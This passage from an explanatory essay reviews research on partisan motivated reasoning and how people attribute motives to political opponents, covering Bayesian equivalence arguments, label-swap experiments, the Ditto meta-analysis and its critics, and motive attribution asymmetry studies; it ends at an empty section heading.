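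The most general result is mathematical. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in a natural model of what Kunda called directional goals, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person who would hold the same beliefs whatever the evidence.

Suppose the critic's evidence supports a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1, but her dislike of the politician leads her to multiply whatever odds she reaches by 3/7. Before the inquiry is postponed, she reports 0.3. Afterwards the evidence supports odds of 2/3, her dislike reduces them to 2/7, and she reports 0.22. An unbiased critic who started at 0.3 would report the same figures, and the two critics' reports would keep matching whatever the politician did next.

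The result does not show that partisans are unbiased. If an unbiased reasoner could reach the same beliefs as any biased one, then finding an unbiased explanation for someone's beliefs proves as little as finding a biased explanation. Bullock makes a related complaint about Bayes' rule, which doesn't specify what people should believe at the start, what evidence they should look at or how they should interpret it. He considers it inadequate as a standard of rationality because it is compatible with so many ways of thinking. A critic who started at 0.01 because of a baseless rumour could follow it perfectly.

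### A defence of the concept

The philosopher Daniel Williams accepts that most of the usual evidence for partisan motivated reasoning also fits explanations that involve no motive. He replies that, besides fitting the evidence, a theory should explain why beliefs lean the way they do, cover many findings with few assumptions, and agree with what psychologists have learned elsewhere.

Williams argues that people who identify with a party become motivated to advocate for it and, without noticing, start to act something like its press secretaries. They look for material that supports the party's case and interpret events in its favour. Good press secretaries rarely invent facts, because nobody would believe them, so Williams expects partisans to accept clear evidence but disagree about what it means. He points to surveys from the Iraq war, in which supporters of both parties came to give similar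 casualty figures for American troops and to accept that no weapons of mass destruction had turned up. Even so, the two sides disagreed about whether the casualties were high and why nobody had found the weapons.

The theory also explains why people believe things they find unpleasant. Partisans who wanted only comfort or a flattering picture of themselves would have little reason to exaggerate the danger their opponents pose. Advocates have good reason to exaggerate it, and the belief that the other side is malicious is among the most useful they can hold.

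Williams's main argument against his critics is that differences in information and trust can explain why Republicans and Democrats disagree, but do not by themselves explain why each party's beliefs keep favouring that party. His critics can answer that partisans trust sources that already lean their way. Williams replies that people also interpret events they judge for themselves in their own side's favour, and that it is odd for someone who wants only the truth to rely on obviously slanted sources. He adds that similar distortions appear in ethnic rivalries and among sports fans, where the critics' explanation would have to hold by coincidence.

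This is a good argument that motivated reasoning is common, though each of its examples is open to the objection about priors. A voter who trusted the Bush administration, for instance, had some reason to think the weapons had existed and Iraq had moved them. The argument is also about populations, so even if Williams is right, a particular critic's low opinion of a particular politician may not come from motivated reasoning.

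### Tests that could tell the difference

One way around the problem of proof is to give people evidence whose correct weight is known. An experimenter might tell participants that a message is true three times in four, which determines how far they should revise their beliefs. People in such experiments generally revise in the right direction, though imperfectly. The economist Michael Thaler asked people for the figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, then sent them a message that it was above or below. Neither message should therefore have seemed more credible than the other, but people tended to trust the one that moved them toward what they wanted to believe.

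Researchers can also use this approach to test whether clever people are more biased, as Kahan's warning about careful thinkers might suggest. *Bayesian or biased?* found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased benchmark.

The reliability of political messages is seldom known. Nobody can say how often ill-meaning politicians release documents, so nobody can calculate how far the critic's trust should have moved. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) therefore uses a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer, based on the fact that the order of evidence should not matter to an unbiased reasoner who ends up with all of it. If the critic sees both the postponed inquiry (ratio 2/3) and the concession (ratio 3), the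 odds go from 3/7 to 6/7, a probability of about 0.46, whichever came first. The order should not matter even when one piece of evidence changes the meaning of the other.

When someone wants her party to be right, the order in which she gets information can matter. If she already knows that a policy is her party's, she can ignore arguments against it as she reads them. If she learns this only after reading the arguments, she can't have ignored them for that reason, and she is unlikely to go back and weigh each one again.

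In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans judged six real state ballot measures, including a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each measure had drawn supporters and opponents from both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, in random order with the endorsements. They said how likely they were to vote for the measure before and after seeing this information.

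Several results that looked like motivated reasoning would also be expected from people who sincerely think their party usually supports good policies. Participants were about 12 points more likely to support a measure when their own party's politicians endorsed it, more than twice the effect of a favourable argument over an unfavourable one. They also rated arguments that fitted their existing view about 10 points better on a 100-point scale.

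Endorsements from a participant's own party mattered no more when they came first. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the study was precise enough to rule out an effect of even one point in the expected direction. Participants also did not remember arguments better when they already knew that the arguments suited their party.

The second study left out party and asked another 1,500 people to write arguments about three of the measures, with a bonus for being persuasive. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned each person a side. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a measure ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people who argued against it. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 points.

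The extra 5 points are hard to explain without motivated reasoning, since everyone had the same kinds of information and wrote the same kind of argument. Part of the difference appeared while people were still reading, which suggests that they gave more weight to material they could use. Memory tests showed a similar pattern, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may trigger motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. This partly fits Williams's account, which proposes advocacy as the motive. But he also expects party loyalty to make people advocates without anyone assigning them the role, and in the first study it apparently did not.

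The null result has limits. The ballot measures had no strong party label, and loyalty might matter more for abortion or immigration. The test would also miss a wish that had shaped people's priors before the study began. It concerned policies, not motives, but researchers could apply it to intentions by describing an ambiguous act and telling some people the actor's party before the details and others after. A larger effect of party among those who learned it first would suggest that partisanship had changed how they read the details.

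### What a motive can tell us

Suspecting a hidden motive is often a reason to stop trusting someone's word. Suppose an official announces that a foreign factory makes chemical weapons, based on intelligence the public can't see. If the official is honest and careful, the probability of the announcement might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The announcement is then nine times as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who started at 0.5 should rise to 0.9. An official who needs a pretext for an air strike might be equally likely to make the announcement whether or not the claim is true, in which case the listener should stay at 0.5.

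The official's motive is a reason to give their word no weight, but it does not show that the claim is false. A listener should become more doubtful than before only if they have reason to think the official would be *more* likely to make the claim if it were false. The same reasoning makes a speaker more credible when a statement goes against their apparent interest. Druckman and McGrath note that a liberal news outlet that criticises a Democrat may become more credible to conservatives.

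Arguments are different from testimony. If the official publishes soil samples and explains how they point to a weapon, others can check the samples and the reasoning. Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence does not depend on why the official wanted to reach it.

The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why people hold a view without first showing that it is wrong. In a 1940s essay, he invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father was arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father said so because he was a man, and the boy concluded that there was no need to refute an opponent. Lewis gave the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Someone has to check the accounts to find out whether this is wishful thinking. The man's wishes matter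 only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

Most political speech combines testimony and argument. A finance minister may defend a tax cut with sound reasoning that depends on an unpublished forecast. The minister's motives bear on whether to believe the forecast but not on whether the reasoning is sound. Those motives are also a reason to look for what the minister left out, since advocates choose their material, as participants did in Little and Nunnari's second study.

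C. S. Lewis used "Bulverism" to mean assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why they hold their view, without first showing that the view is false. Asking about motives is not Bulverism when the motive is the question, as when voters are deciding whether to trust a candidate with power. But Lewis's point applies to the charge of motivated reasoning. Showing that critics want a politician to be acting in bad faith is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not show that the politician is acting in good faith.

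## Experiments that change only the actor's party

In real politics, rival camps rarely judge the same act. An American who approved of the 1998 strikes on Iraq but condemned the 2026 operation in Venezuela may have had good reasons for treating them differently, since the presidents, enemies and plans were different. Label-swap experiments remove those differences. Researchers write several versions of a story about an act, changing only the actor's party or group, and randomly assign each participant to read one version.

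Readers need to be assigned to stories at random because people who seek out news of Republican misconduct are probably already angrier at Republicans. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers similar on average in temperament, knowledge and opinion, so any gap in their ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the party label. Researchers also need readers from both parties, so that they can tell whether each side is favouring its own or both share a low opinion of one party. Even if each side judges the other's actor more harshly, that alone doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

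### Motives for the same vote

Most label-swap experiments measure how wrong people think an act was. In *Biases in inferences about representatives’ motives may reinforce political acrimony*, the political scientist David Doherty (2015) asked about motives directly. In two experiments, people read about a representative who supported or opposed a bill, which concerned funding for nuclear power plants in one experiment and farm subsidies in the other. Doherty randomly assigned the representative's party and, independently, his position. Participants then rated how important each of 13 motives was in explaining that position. Five concerned political self-interest, such as re-election or pressure from party leaders, four concerned serving the public, and four concerned the representative's own values and policy preferences.

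Partisans thought a representative was substantially more driven by public service and principle when he belonged to their own party than when he belonged to the other. His party had no bearing on which position he took, so the gap can't come from opponents taking worse positions. Agreeing with him about the bill had a similar effect.

The results for self-interest were weaker. Agreement about the bill did not reliably affect attributions of self-interest in either experiment, and shared party did so in only one. So readers mostly gave opponents less credit for good motives, and accused them of selfish ones only a little more often. None of the 13 motives was malicious, so the experiments can't show whether people also suspect opponents of wanting to do harm.

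This comes close to the test that the dispute over party and policy called for, in which observers know and share a politician's view and only the party changes. But Doherty's readers learned the representative's position on only one bill, and could still guess the rest of his views from his party. It is also unclear whether the motives people saw in him affected their overall rating. Those who saw him as public-spirited or principled rated him much more highly, but Doherty points out that they may have formed their overall opinion first and chosen motives to match. Seeing him as self-interested hardly lowered the overall rating.

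The psychologists Geoffrey Munro, Carrie Weih and Jeffrey Tsai used the name *motivated suspicion* in 2010 for uneven attributions of this kind.

### Stolen signs and false phone calls

Unlike a representative's vote, a dirty campaign trick usually can't have respectable motives, so an experiment about one tests whether people apply a double standard to conduct that nearly everyone would call wrong. Claassen and Ensley (2017), in *Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal*, describe an experiment in a nationally representative survey of 1,000 Americans in 2010. Some respondents read that a campaign had stolen its opponent's yard signs. Others read that it had used automated phone calls to give the opponent's likely supporters the wrong polling hours. The campaign was Republican in some versions and Democratic in others. Respondents said how serious such actions were and whether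 they were justified.

Partisans on both sides thought the trick was more serious and less justifiable when the other party was responsible. Claassen and Ensley then compared partisans with independents and found that partisans judged their own party's trick about as severely as independents did, but judged the other party's trick more severely. By this comparison, the double standard came entirely from extra harshness toward opponents, not from excusing their own side.

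The gap was modest. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) put it at a correlation of 0.19, where 0 would mean that the rating didn't depend on whose side played the trick and 1 that it depended on nothing else. The correlation was 0.17 on the left and 0.23 on the right, a difference small enough to arise easily by chance.

Claassen and Ensley expected people to judge the phone calls much more severely than the stolen signs, since the calls could keep people from voting, but the ratings were nearly the same. Each respondent read about only one trick and had nothing to compare it with, so the ratings may reflect a general reaction to cheating more than a careful judgement of the particular offence. They also don't measure how people judge intent, because stealing a yard sign is clearly deliberate.

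### How much intent it takes to condemn someone

In *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, Staples and Plaks (2024) examined whether people need less evidence of bad intent to condemn an opponent. They distinguish two meanings of "intentional". An actor has distal intent, or intent about the end, when they have the harmful goal in mind while acting. They have proximal intent, or intent about the means, when they carry out the physical act with awareness and control.

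The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. If a man aims a gun at his neighbour, meaning to kill him, and the neighbour dies of a heart attack from fear before the man can fire, the man intended the death but did not bring it about by the means he intended. If the man is instead practising on a target so that he can kill the neighbour later, and the neighbour walks in front of the bullet, he pulled the trigger deliberately but was trying to hit the target at that moment.

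Their first study, with 397 online participants in 2014, concerned race. Participants read about Alex, who wants to tie up his former girlfriend and drown her in a lake. Four versions of the story combined the two kinds of intent in every possible way, and a photograph showed Alex as either Black or White. Participants, nearly all of them non-Black, judged the Black Alex more harshly only in the version where he was thinking about killing her but she died because she tripped, hit her head and fell into the water as she fled. His race made no difference when the killing went to plan, or when she fell by accident while he was thinking about how to untangle a rope.

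The second study recruited 1,054 people online in 2022 and varied the actor's politics instead of his race. Participants saw eight social media posts by the actor, four neutral and four that were either all liberal or all conservative. They then read one of four versions of a story in which the actor kills his uncle for an inheritance. Staples and Plaks combined four ratings into one score: how intentional his actions were, whether he did it on purpose, how negatively people should judge him and how much blame he should receive. They compared 465 of the most liberal participants with 464 of the most conservative.

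| What the man had in mind | More liberal participants | More conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Both the end and the means | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| The end only | No significant gap | Slightly harsher on the liberal (0.17, not significant) |
| The means only | Harsher on the conservative (0.23) | No significant gap |
| Neither | Harsher on the conservative (0.37) | Slightly harsher on the liberal (0.17, not significant) |

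The figures are standardised effects and can be read like the correlations above. The more liberal participants needed less evidence of intent to murder to condemn a conservative than to condemn a liberal. The more conservative participants leaned the opposite way, but too weakly to rule out chance. The sample had few conservatives, so this doesn't show that they are fairer. The more conservative group averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint, and Staples and Plaks say that "centrists" might be a more accurate name for it.

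Staples and Plaks expected more bias where intent was ambiguous, as Kunda's account would predict, because people need material to build a case. The first study's results fit this prediction, but the second's fit only in part, because the gap was largest in the version they had written as a clear accident. Staples and Plaks suggest that readers still found signs of malice in the text, or that people feel free to show hostility toward political opponents that they would hide toward people of another race.

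The first suggestion has some merit, because in stories of this type the actor has wanted his victim dead from the start. Even when the death is an accident, readers know that he was thinking of murder earlier in the day. The scale may also partly explain the lack of a gap in the clearest murders. Ratings bunched toward the harsh end, which left little room to condemn an opponent more.

### Breaking the rules of democracy

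Officials who bend election rules usually do so openly, so any double standard concerns what people will tolerate. Paul Teas, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tested for one in *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), which reports two experiments with 2,352 participants in total. The experiments examined violations of democratic norms, the written and unwritten rules that keep political competition fair. In a design similar to the label swap, they kept the act the same and randomly varied whether it helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no stated effect on either party.

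*Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 980 people read three invented news stories. In one, an official sharply cut the time allowed for voting by mail. In another, a governor ignored warnings that hackers had reached the voting machines, and in the third, a governor vetoed a popular bill from the opposing party. Members of both parties objected less to violations that helped their own party and more to violations that hurt it.

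But Republicans objected less than Democrats to the limit on voting by mail, even when the story didn't say that it would help Republicans. Republicans' opposition also fell more than Democrats' did when a violation benefited their own side.

The second experiment gave each of 1,372 people just one story. In one, a governor cut election funding, which closed polling places. In another, a president designated a domestic political group as a terrorist organisation, which barred its members from running for office. This time Democrats and Republicans were equally biased in favour of violations that helped their own party, and Republicans were no more tolerant than Democrats of closing polling places.

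Teas argues that if Republicans were generally less committed to democracy, the difference should have appeared in both experiments. He attributes the difference to voting by mail, which politicians had spent years attacking or defending. This plausibly explains why Republicans objected less to the limit, whichever party it helped. It is less certain to explain why they responded more to their own party's advantage, because the second experiment also changed the design, and people who read three stories in a row may answer differently from people who read one.

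Teas also measured how democratic and how fair people thought each action was. In the first experiment, Republicans did not rate the violations that helped them as more democratic, but they did rate them as fair. They seem to have recognized the violations as violations and relaxed the standard they judged them by. People who openly say that bending a rule is fair are not hiding their aims, so this isn't bad faith in the sense used here, though a Democrat might take it as proof of bad faith.

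People can favour their own side in such experiments and still mostly oppose breaking the rules. In the surveys in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, majorities of both parties opposed every violation listed. The parties differed by at most 5.2 percentage points on any item, and the more tolerant party varied by item. *It's Not Just Trump* reports the same dependence on the actor's party for real presidents from 2006 to 2021.

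### Whether one camp is more biased

Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average member of each party. Democrats thought it fitted Republicans much better than it fitted Democrats, and Republicans thought the reverse. To find out whether either was right, the team pooled 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants. This is the meta-analysis that Clark and colleagues cited for their claim that the two camps are about equally biased.

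In every experiment that Ditto and colleagues included, liberals and conservatives evaluated nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their side. Some researchers changed the source. In one study, participants read the same welfare policy, described as supported by either congressional Democrats or Republicans. Others changed the content. A well-known study of the death penalty reversed the results of the research that participants read but kept its methods the same. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterwards, because those attitudes would differ between the two sides even if both had treated the evidence fairly.

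| Experiments | Number | Bias on the left | Bias on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 0.235 | 0.255 |
| Changed the source | 27 | 0.246 | 0.253 |
| Changed the content | 24 | 0.221 | 0.259 |
| About a president's conduct | 5 | 0.298 | 0.254 |

The overall correlation between whether information suited a person's side and how they rated it was 0.245, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. In a direct comparison, the two camps' bias differed by 0.009 (margin of error −0.020 to 0.038), so an average difference large enough to matter is unlikely in experiments of this kind. Individual experiments varied widely, though, from almost no bias to a correlation of 0.70, and in some, one camp was clearly more biased than the other. Unpublished studies showed about half as much bias as published ones (0.139 against 0.266), so the overall figure may be somewhat too high.

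The meta-analysis is less informative about judgements of people than its size suggests, because most of the experiments were about policies or scientific findings. Besides the five on presidents, only a few concerned anyone's conduct.

In *False Equivalence* (2019), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost rejected the conclusion for two main reasons. They argued that the original researchers, who had mostly not set out to compare liberals with conservatives, chose issues and materials that tended to hide any difference. They also argued that the experiments did not measure irrational bias at all. Someone who already has grounds for a belief can reasonably be more doubtful of information that contradicts it, so they thought it incoherent to call people biased without a standard for how accurate or consistent their judgements are. Citing other research on how the two camps think, they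 held that good habits of reasoning were more common among American liberals.

Ditto's team replied in the same issue, in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019). They pointed out that the experiments covered many of the most heated issues in American politics, including abortion, guns, immigration and health care, though they had no evidence that the list was representative. They also argued that researchers who weren't comparing liberals and conservatives had no reason to want the two groups to show equal bias, and that since most social psychologists are liberal, their choice of topics might just as easily have hidden liberal bias.

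Neither side could show what a representative set of political questions would look like, and Ditto doubts that anyone could draw one up. The choice of questions clearly matters. Teas got a different answer when he changed the scenarios, and *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which the parties differed in how much they wanted to punish politicians for moral violations. The average of 51 experiments is better evidence than any one of them, but it covers only the topics that researchers happened to pick.

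Ditto's team used the distinction between a prior and a likelihood ratio to discuss rationality. A person's prior should affect what they believe after reading a study, but it should not decide how good they think the study is. Anyone who judged evidence only by whether it agreed with them would never discover a mistake, and neither would a critic who explains away every concession an opponent makes.

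That is a fair account of the extreme case, but Baron and Jost's point still partly holds in milder ones. A reader who has good reasons for a belief but can't tell how careful a study was can reasonably take a contrary result as some evidence that the study was careless. Ditto similarly concedes that relying on a trusted party's endorsement is a reasonable shortcut when a policy is unfamiliar.

The team gave three examples of other experiments whose results they thought were much harder to defend as rational. One was the study of dirty tricks. In another, people who watched a video of a protest were more likely to see intimidation, as the law defines it, if they opposed the protesters' cause. In the third, people's judgments of whether an unclear mark on a ballot counted as a vote depended on whose candidate it favoured. They argued that the only prior that could justify such verdicts is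 a vague belief that "my side is composed of better people than the other side". A voter might reasonably expect opponents to play more dirty tricks, but that doesn't justify judging the same trick more harshly when an opponent plays it.

The protest study is the most useful of these for judgements of intention, because calling conduct intimidating is a claim about what the protesters were doing. The correlation was 0.37 among 200 people, and nearly the same on the left and the right. The ballot example is the clearest in principle, since a party's character has no bearing on what a mark means. In the team's own meta-analysis, however, the ballot study had a correlation of 0.04 among 100 students, which is indistinguishable from zero.

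Ditto's team also asked 401 Americans whether findings like these showed bias. Each person considered one of four findings, three of them political and one about people who rated an essay more highly when they thought a man had written it. More than 90% said yes in every case, and liberals and conservatives agreed. This shows that people reject the double standard once someone describes it, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour is irrational. In some of the original experiments, such as the one on dirty tricks, each participant saw only one version of the story, so the double standard wasn't visible to them.

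The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. Ditto replies that even if liberals' beliefs were more accurate, this would not show that liberals reason more fairly, because they might have better news sources. The distinction between accurate beliefs and fair reasoning matters even more for intentions, because researchers can sometimes check whether people are right about crime rates but rarely whether they are right about what a politician wanted.

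### What the design leaves open

Most of these experiments use invented actors. Readers know almost nothing about an invented representative except his party, so party may influence them more than it would with a familiar politician. On the other hand, few people feel much loyalty to an invented governor, and they lose nothing if he turns out to be corrupt. Ditto and colleagues suspect that bias looks more blatant in real politics, where people's wishes and expectations push them in the same direction, than it does in experiments.

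Many of the samples are also narrow. Staples and Plaks recruited participants through websites that pay people to complete studies, which is why they had so few conservatives. Claassen and Ensley's survey was nationally representative, but it covered one country in one year. Driscoll and co-authors ran an experiment within representative surveys in Germany, the United States, Hungary and Poland, and found partisan bias in how participants thought officials should be punished for breaking a local mask rule. This suggests that the pattern is not only American, but the experiment measured punishment, so we can't assume that attributions of motive would follow the same pattern in all four countries.

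The hardest limitation to remove is that a party label carries information. In Doherty's experiments, a Democrat might read that a Republican supports a bill she likes. If she has found that Republicans seldom share her reasons, she may sensibly guess that this one wants to please a donor or win the next election. Her guess could be wrong without coming from dislike. Ditto and colleagues call this a catch-22, because no experiment can change people's wishes without also giving them different information.

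Staples and Plaks partly avoid the problem because their stories state what the man was thinking when his uncle died. Readers did not have to guess it from his politics, so their expectations about liberals and conservatives should have mattered much less. The remaining weakness is that the score adds ratings of intent to ratings of blame. Participants who disliked the man's posts may have blamed him more without believing he meant more harm.

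## Studies that ask what moves the other side

Few label-swap experiments have people name a motive, and Doherty's, which did, offered no malicious ones. In other studies, researchers ask people what drives their own side and the other, and allow answers such as hatred or selfishness. The sides are real groups that differ in more than their names, so a harsh rating of one could be accurate. But researchers can ask both sides the same questions and compare each side's view of the other with the other's account of itself.

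### Love of one's own side, hatred of the other

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, expected people in a conflict to think that their own side fights mainly out of love for its people and the other side mainly out of hatred. They called this pattern *motive attribution asymmetry* and looked for it first among American partisans.

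Researchers recruited 285 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to say what motivated either their own party or the opposing party when the two came into conflict. Participants rated three motives of love (empathy, compassion and kindness toward the party's own people) and three of hate (dislike, indifference and hatred toward the other party's people), each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

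The next two studies were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Interviewers spoke to 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in person in the West Bank and Gaza. They asked both groups why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Respondents rated two possible reasons, love of the supporters' own side and hatred of the other side, on a scale from 1 (certainly no) to 4 (certainly yes).

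| Who answered | Own side, love | Own side, hate | Other side, love | Other side, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans (scale 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

People in all three samples rated love as a stronger motive than hate for their own side, and hate as stronger than love for the other side, though Palestinians rated the two almost equally for themselves. The contrast was sharper when people had to pick one motive, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*. Among Israelis, 72% said love mattered more in Israelis' support for the bombing, and 90% said hatred mattered more in Palestinians' support for the rockets. Among Palestinians, 58% said love mattered more for their own side, and 83% said hatred mattered more for the Israeli side.

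The two peoples ranked the motives in opposite orders, so at least one of them was wrong about Israelis and at least one was wrong about Palestinians. The surveys can't show which. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a "response tendency (rather than error)", so they found that people tend to answer this way, not that any particular answer is false.

The questions also limited the answers people could give. A Democrat who thought that Republicans acted from greed, or from a mistaken theory of the economy, could only choose how much love and how much hate to attribute to them. Love meant love for the party's own people, so someone who thought their party was serving the whole country had no obvious way to say so.

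Waytz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is motivated reasoning, and the other does not depend on what people want to believe. People show affection mostly among friends and anger mostly in front of rivals, so a rival group's hatred is easier to see than its loyalty. Social media may add to this. *Partisanship on Social Media* reports that American politicians' posts lean toward affection for their own party, while ordinary users engage more with hostility toward the other one. Even people trying to be fair could easily overestimate how much their opponents hate them if they judged by the posts that get the most attention.

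In a fourth study, the researchers asked 498 other Israelis why a typical Palestinian supported the rocket fire, and 91% of those who chose between the two motives chose hatred. The more an Israeli attributed the support to hatred, the less willing they were to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) or to vote for a two-state peace deal (−0.15). Those who attributed it more to hatred were also more likely to think that Palestinians could never change their basic character (0.27). They were less likely to expect Palestinians to respond to a freeze on settlement building by seeking peace, and more likely to expect them to take it as a victory and attack again.

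The paper's title states that the asymmetry "drives" conflict, but these correlations are modest and the study can't show which came first. An Israeli who had given up on negotiation after years of failed talks might have inferred the hatred from the failure. Israelis who gave more weight to Palestinians' love of their own people were slightly less willing to negotiate (−0.11) and slightly more inclined to see Palestinian character as fixed. They may have taken that love as a sign of determination. The researchers also asked some participants to imagine a typical Palestinian caring for a family and grieving for a loved one, but this did not change the motives they assigned.

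### Threat

Hughes and Stewart (2025) report what they describe as the first replication in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*. They put nearly the same questions to 635 American partisans in December 2018, but replaced "indifference", which had fitted poorly with the other two hate items, with "disdain". The asymmetry was again large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.258, compared with 0.23 in the original American study.

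Hughes and Stewart also measured how threatened people felt by the other party, using 24 statements about matters such as its values and its hold on positions of power. They subtracted each person's hate rating from their love rating. This score was about 1.2 points lower for each standard deviation of extra threat among people rating the other party, but threat made no detectable difference among people rating their own party. Claassen and Ensley's experiment on dirty tricks had a similar result.

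In a second study, Hughes and Stewart surveyed 641 people in 2019 and 500 of them again three months later. The same pattern appeared in both surveys. People who had felt more threatened in the first survey also attributed worse motives to the other party in the second, by about half a point for each standard deviation of threat, but rated their own party no differently. The link remained after adjusting for ideology and for how strongly people identified with their party.

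We would expect this result if feeling threatened makes people see malice. But it is weak evidence that threat comes first, because the analysis did not adjust for the motives people assigned in the first survey, and a long-standing low opinion of the other party could explain both answers. Neither study was an experiment on threat, and Hughes and Stewart did not preregister their analysis plans.

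### Selfish, stupid or wicked

Other researchers have asked about faults besides hatred. *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (Reeder and colleagues, 2005) found that opponents of the Iraq war saw more selfish motives behind the war than its supporters did. The study found a similar bias in how people explained ordinary citizens' views on the war, abortion, and gay marriage. Reeder, a social psychologist, told the Washington Post that people find it hard to believe that someone reached a different conclusion in good faith, according to Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*. We would expect this from naive realism.

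Part of the gap could be sound inference, since anyone who finds the public case for a war weak has a reason to suspect that its supporters have another motive. But the bias appeared mainly among people who were highly involved in the issue. If it came only from finding the other side's case weak, it should also have appeared among less involved people who found it weak. Highly involved people argue more, and arguing seemed to produce motivated reasoning in Little and Nunnari's experiments, so the two findings are consistent. However, involved people may also know more and have better grounds for their suspicions.

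Hartman and colleagues tested the columnist Charles Krauthammer's remark that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Besides the ratings already described, they ran three more studies, with 1,660 people in total. In every study, both camps rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral.

Hartman and colleagues based one of these studies on a real vote. In November 2018, North Carolinians voted on six amendments to the state constitution, including one requiring voters to show photo identification. Conservatives generally voted for the amendments and liberals against them. Three weeks later, the researchers asked residents of the state why so many people on each side had voted as they did. Using the same twelve descriptions and 1-to-7 scale as before, participants rated the other side's voters 4.18 for unintelligence and 3.19 for immorality.

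The gap was smaller in a sample meant to represent the whole country. Partisans in that sample gave the average member of the other party 4.35 for unintelligence and 3.98 for immorality, on a scale where 4 was the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. So on average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that their opponents were immoral. Democrats rated Republicans more harshly than Republicans rated Democrats. The sample may have been less representative than intended, because the researchers dropped 501 of the original 1,350 people for failing attention checks.

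The finding that people see political opponents as "more stupid than evil" depends on which descriptions count as stupidity. The unintelligence scale includes "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with", and a partisan could say both about a clever opponent who argues in bad faith. The finding may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds to anyone worried about accusations of bad faith.

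Partisans can think much worse of each other than these averages suggest. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys about conduct that almost nobody defends, such as embezzlement, animal abuse, wrongful imprisonment and watching child pornography. In a representative survey of 641 Democrats and Republicans, fewer than 5% of either liberals or conservatives called any of these acceptable. Another 700 partisans guessed, on average, that about 23% of the other party approved. Republicans thought that 15% of Democrats accepted child pornography.

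Participants also guessed that 13% of their own party approved. People often overestimate small percentages, which would explain much of the error about opponents too. Only the difference between the two guesses, about 10 points, depends on party. That is still considerable for a question about how many fellow citizens condone abuse.

Puryear and colleagues also analysed 5.8 million tweets that 5,806 partisan accounts posted between 2013 and 2021, counting words such as "thief", "pedophile" and "felon". In 2013 these words were no more common in tweets about politics than in tweets about celebrities, but in later years they were. The accounts used them about political targets a few dozen times in 2013 and more than 500 times a year from 2016 on. This shows that partisans increasingly discussed crime and depravity in connection with politics, but not how often they did so unfairly, because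 word counts can't distinguish a slander from a report of a conviction.

The researchers then tested whether people would see an opponent differently after learning that the opponent condemned blatant wrongs. They told 810 people to expect to solve word puzzles with a partner, whom the researchers had invented. Some participants learned that the partner was an ally, some that the partner strongly supported the other side, and some that the partner was an opponent who condemned six blatant wrongs. Participants then rated how far the partner lacked human qualities such as warmth and rationality, on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning fewer of these qualities. They gave the ordinary opponent 3.75, the ally 2.66 and the opponent who condemned the wrongs 2.60. A different partner was requested by 16.7% of those given the ordinary opponent, 9.8% of those given the opponent who condemned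 the wrongs and 5.8% of those given the ally. More people quit the study when given an opponent than an ally, so the most hostile participants may be missing from the results.

In another experiment, learning that one opponent condemned all six wrongs lowered participants' estimates of the share of the opposing party that approved of such acts from about 15% to 9%. Learning that the opponent condemned just one of them had no such effect. Learning that an opponent enjoyed the same ordinary activities, such as listening to music, also helped, but less than learning that the opponent condemned the wrongs.

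These corrections worked even though participants should have learned almost nothing from them, since nearly everyone condemns embezzlement. In a pilot study, 80% of people predicted that learning such things would not change their view of someone. The corrections' effect suggests that participants doubted their opponents' basic decency but did not hold those doubts firmly. An observer with an inherent bad faith model would have dismissed the opponent's answers as insincere. The researchers measured the effect within a single session, so nobody knows how long it lasts.

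### Do the ratings match what the other side reports?

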